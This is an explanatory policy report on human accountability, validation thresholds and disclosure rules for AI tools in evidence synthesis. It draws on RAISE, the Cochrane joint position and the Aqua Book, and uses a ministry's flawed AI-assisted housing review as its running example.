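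Cochrane has adopted a joint position based on RAISE with three partner bodies: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out what it asks of people who publish with the four bodies. Authors are accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review, including the decision to use AI. They have to show that the tool is methodologically sound, that it won't make the conclusions less reliable, and that it suits this particular review. They should also report:

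- the tool's name and version, and the dates they used it
- which parts of the review it affected
- the justification for using it, with evidence of how well it performs
- any interest they have in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations and how these might have affected the review

Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs, data and code as well. (A ministry isn't bound by any of this unless it adopts the rules or publishes with one of the four bodies.)

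Authors have to declare AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as which studies to include or how certain the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare AI that only improves spelling, grammar or structure. An author might think this exemption covers completing and formatting citations, the task that produced Deloitte's false references. It would be safer to require disclosure whenever AI is used on the references.

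OraCore's *DARA shows how think tanks can use AI with trust* describes an AI research assistant that drafts papers under human supervision at iNNOV8, a think tank in Sulaymaniyah, Iraq. iNNOV8 promises to label AI-generated work and to show the methods and prompts where possible.

### Testing the tool inside the review

Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, reports that RAISE currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every tool based on a language model. The required mitigation depends on the task. For drafting text, a person has to check the output. For screening studies, extracting data or assessing quality, the authors have to test the tool within their own review, as Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, explain. (RAISE calls the first "verification" and the second "validation",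 so the words mean something different here than in the Aqua Book.)

The housing agent's main error was in assessing quality, so that step would have needed such a test. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, describe one for screening. People screen more than 100 records by hand, and the model then screens the same records. If the model's decisions agree well enough with theirs, and in particular if it rarely rejects a relevant study, it can screen the rest. Hollands and colleagues warn that a good overall score can hide poor results for some kinds of record, such as reports with short abstracts. There were only three housing studies, so a person could assess them all.

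*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering researchers, is stricter. It would let AI assess the quality of studies and the strength of the evidence only to check assessments people have already made. Under this rule, the agent would not have chosen the weights.

There is no agreement on how accurate a tool has to be. Cochrane is testing several in about 15 review updates and has set limits in advance for dropping one. For screening, the researchers drop a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. A tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies can stay because its true rate might still be above 95%. The researchers would drop one that finds 180 of 200, which is also 90%, because the upper end of its interval is below 94%.

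RAISE also has a category for tools whose accuracy nobody has established, which authors may use only for "exploratory and supplementary" purposes. Hollands and colleagues put their own AI-assisted maps of research in this category. They use the maps in early discussions with government policy teams in England about what a full review should cover. If a map were central to a decision, even one about which research gaps to fund, they would need to establish its accuracy first. The ministry could likewise use the agent's draft to plan a proper review of mediation, but not to decide whether to fund mediation.

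### What tool developers must show

Authors can't judge a tool without information from its developers, so Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to publish how the tool works, its terms of use, full reports of their tests, and the tool's strengths, limitations and possible biases. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* adds that RAISE asks developers to avoid unnecessary commercial secrecy, including about training data.

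Before using a tool, authors check its purpose, training and test data, performance, usability, and terms and documentation. Flemyng lists reasons to stop, such as having only the developer's own studies as evidence or no way to audit the output. Suppose the housing agent's developer had published tests of how well the agent finds studies but not of how well it judges them. The authors should have noticed the gap and assessed the studies themselves.

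The duties on developers are much weaker than those on authors. Developers who ignore them risk only losing some users, whereas authors may be unable to publish with the four bodies. Flemyng found that some developers publish the missing information when asked. A ministry has more leverage because it can write these duties into its contract before paying for a tool.

### Who should have caught the Carrow study

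| Person | What should have exposed the error | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, or lead author under RAISE | Reading Carrow and seeing that it had no comparison group | Quality assessment and decisions log |
| Assurer | Recalculating the average without Carrow | List of checks and results |
| Approver | Asking whether anyone had checked the weights | Assurance statement and approval |
| Commissioner | Asking why one result was so much larger than the others | Signed specification and the limitations in the report |

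The analyst had the first chance to catch the error, but the assurer's failure is more serious because the assurer's job is to find what the analyst missed. Checking the average by removing one of its three studies takes a minute. The approver has to review the evidence that somebody checked the calculation, but doesn't have to redo it. The commissioner is least to blame, unless the ministry set a deadline that left no time for checks.

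The records should also show which kind of failure occurred. If the assurance statement lists the weights as checked, the assurer made a mistake or didn't do the check. If it lists them as unchecked for lack of time, the approver and the commissioner knowingly accepted the risk. If there is no statement, the approver should not have approved the review.

The Aqua Book has no detailed procedure for correcting a published analysis, but the roles it defines suggest one. The analyst corrects the weights and rewrites the conclusion, the assurer checks the new version, and the approver signs it off. The commissioner then reconsiders the decision, because an effect of 5% or 6% is below the threshold. Under the joint position, the authors are responsible for the findings and so for correcting them, whatever the agent or its developer did wrong.

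The ministry should also explain publicly what happened. When England's Department for Education made an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25, it investigated why its quality assurance had missed the mistake. It also commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. ENISA's note that it had edited some references was far less informative.

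### Whether one named person should answer

Some people argue that a named human must answer for everything they sign. Hollands and colleagues hold authors responsible for the claims in a map of the evidence, "not the AI tool or its developers". In *PARIS*, which presents a multi-agent system for literature reviews, Cruz (2026) gives the usual reason an AI tool can't be an author, which is that it can't take responsibility. There is also a practical argument, because when several parties share responsibility, each can refer a complaint to another, as happened in Australia. Someone whose name will be on a report also has a reason to refuse to sign a bad one.

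Others object that a signature means little if the signatory could not check the work, and that the signatory then becomes a scapegoat. South African members of parliament raised this worry about the two officials suspended over the draft AI policy. An agent can make the problem worse by producing more than anyone has time to check.

Kitchenham and colleagues want people to keep final responsibility, but some of their findings support the objection. Platforms that run a whole review don't always show the output of each stage, so the signatory may not be able to see how the agent weighted the studies. Researchers who hand tasks to AI may also lose the ability to judge the results.

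Cruz points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation. At PARIS's checkpoints, the reviewer sees the agent's recommendation before deciding. In one run, the researcher still overrode three of seven borderline recommendations. In another, the researcher handed a checkpoint to a second language model, and the system's design did not prevent this. A record containing only "checkpoint passed" could therefore refer to a checkpoint that no person reviewed. The record should name the person who reviewed it and list what they changed.

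The alternative is to give commissioners and developers duties of their own. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, a review of research on keeping clinical guidelines up to date, interprets RAISE as making developers and users share responsibility for transparency, validation and governance. Kitchenham and colleagues note that RAISE also has recommendations for funders and commissioners. Both sources support shared duties, but neither argues for reducing authors' responsibility.

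The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a developer can be given a duty without relieving the author of theirs. Institutions can stay responsible too, as when a US court held HHS to its published reasons without asking who had written them, or when Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The main disagreement is over errors that the signatory had no way of finding. If the housing agent's developer had hidden the weights, it would be unfair to blame the lead author for choosing them, but the author would still be to blame for signing a review whose weights nobody could see.

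A named person therefore seems necessary, if only because somebody has to issue any correction. In fairness, the ministry has to give that person the run log, enough time and the right to refuse to sign. The person should also list beside the signature which checks they made, so that it doesn't imply they checked everything.

### Whether sign-off and disclosure reduce errors

Neither the Aqua Book nor the joint position cites a study that compares error rates with and without sign-off or disclosure. Sign-off and disclosure both seem reasonable, but their effect on errors is an assumption.

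The indirect evidence on disclosure is discouraging. Deloitte disclosed its AI use in Western Australia but still produced false references, and the four conferences with untraceable citations had disclosure rules. Readers can use disclosure to decide what to check, but someone still has to check it.

Sign-off also fails sometimes, as the school funding error shows. The evidence is better for having a second person do the work independently. Flemyng and colleagues cite a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed about 13% of the relevant studies. If two people each missed 13% independently, both would miss the same study less than 2% of the time (0.13 × 0.13), though in practice their mistakes would overlap more. An assurer could provide this kind of independent check by assessing the housing studies before seeing the agent's weights, instead of only reading and signing the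 finished review.

The UK's energy department, which already trains its staff with a deliberately sabotaged model, could test the effect of signatures. It could give reviewers reports with planted errors, tell a random half that their names will appear on the published version, and compare how many errors each group finds.
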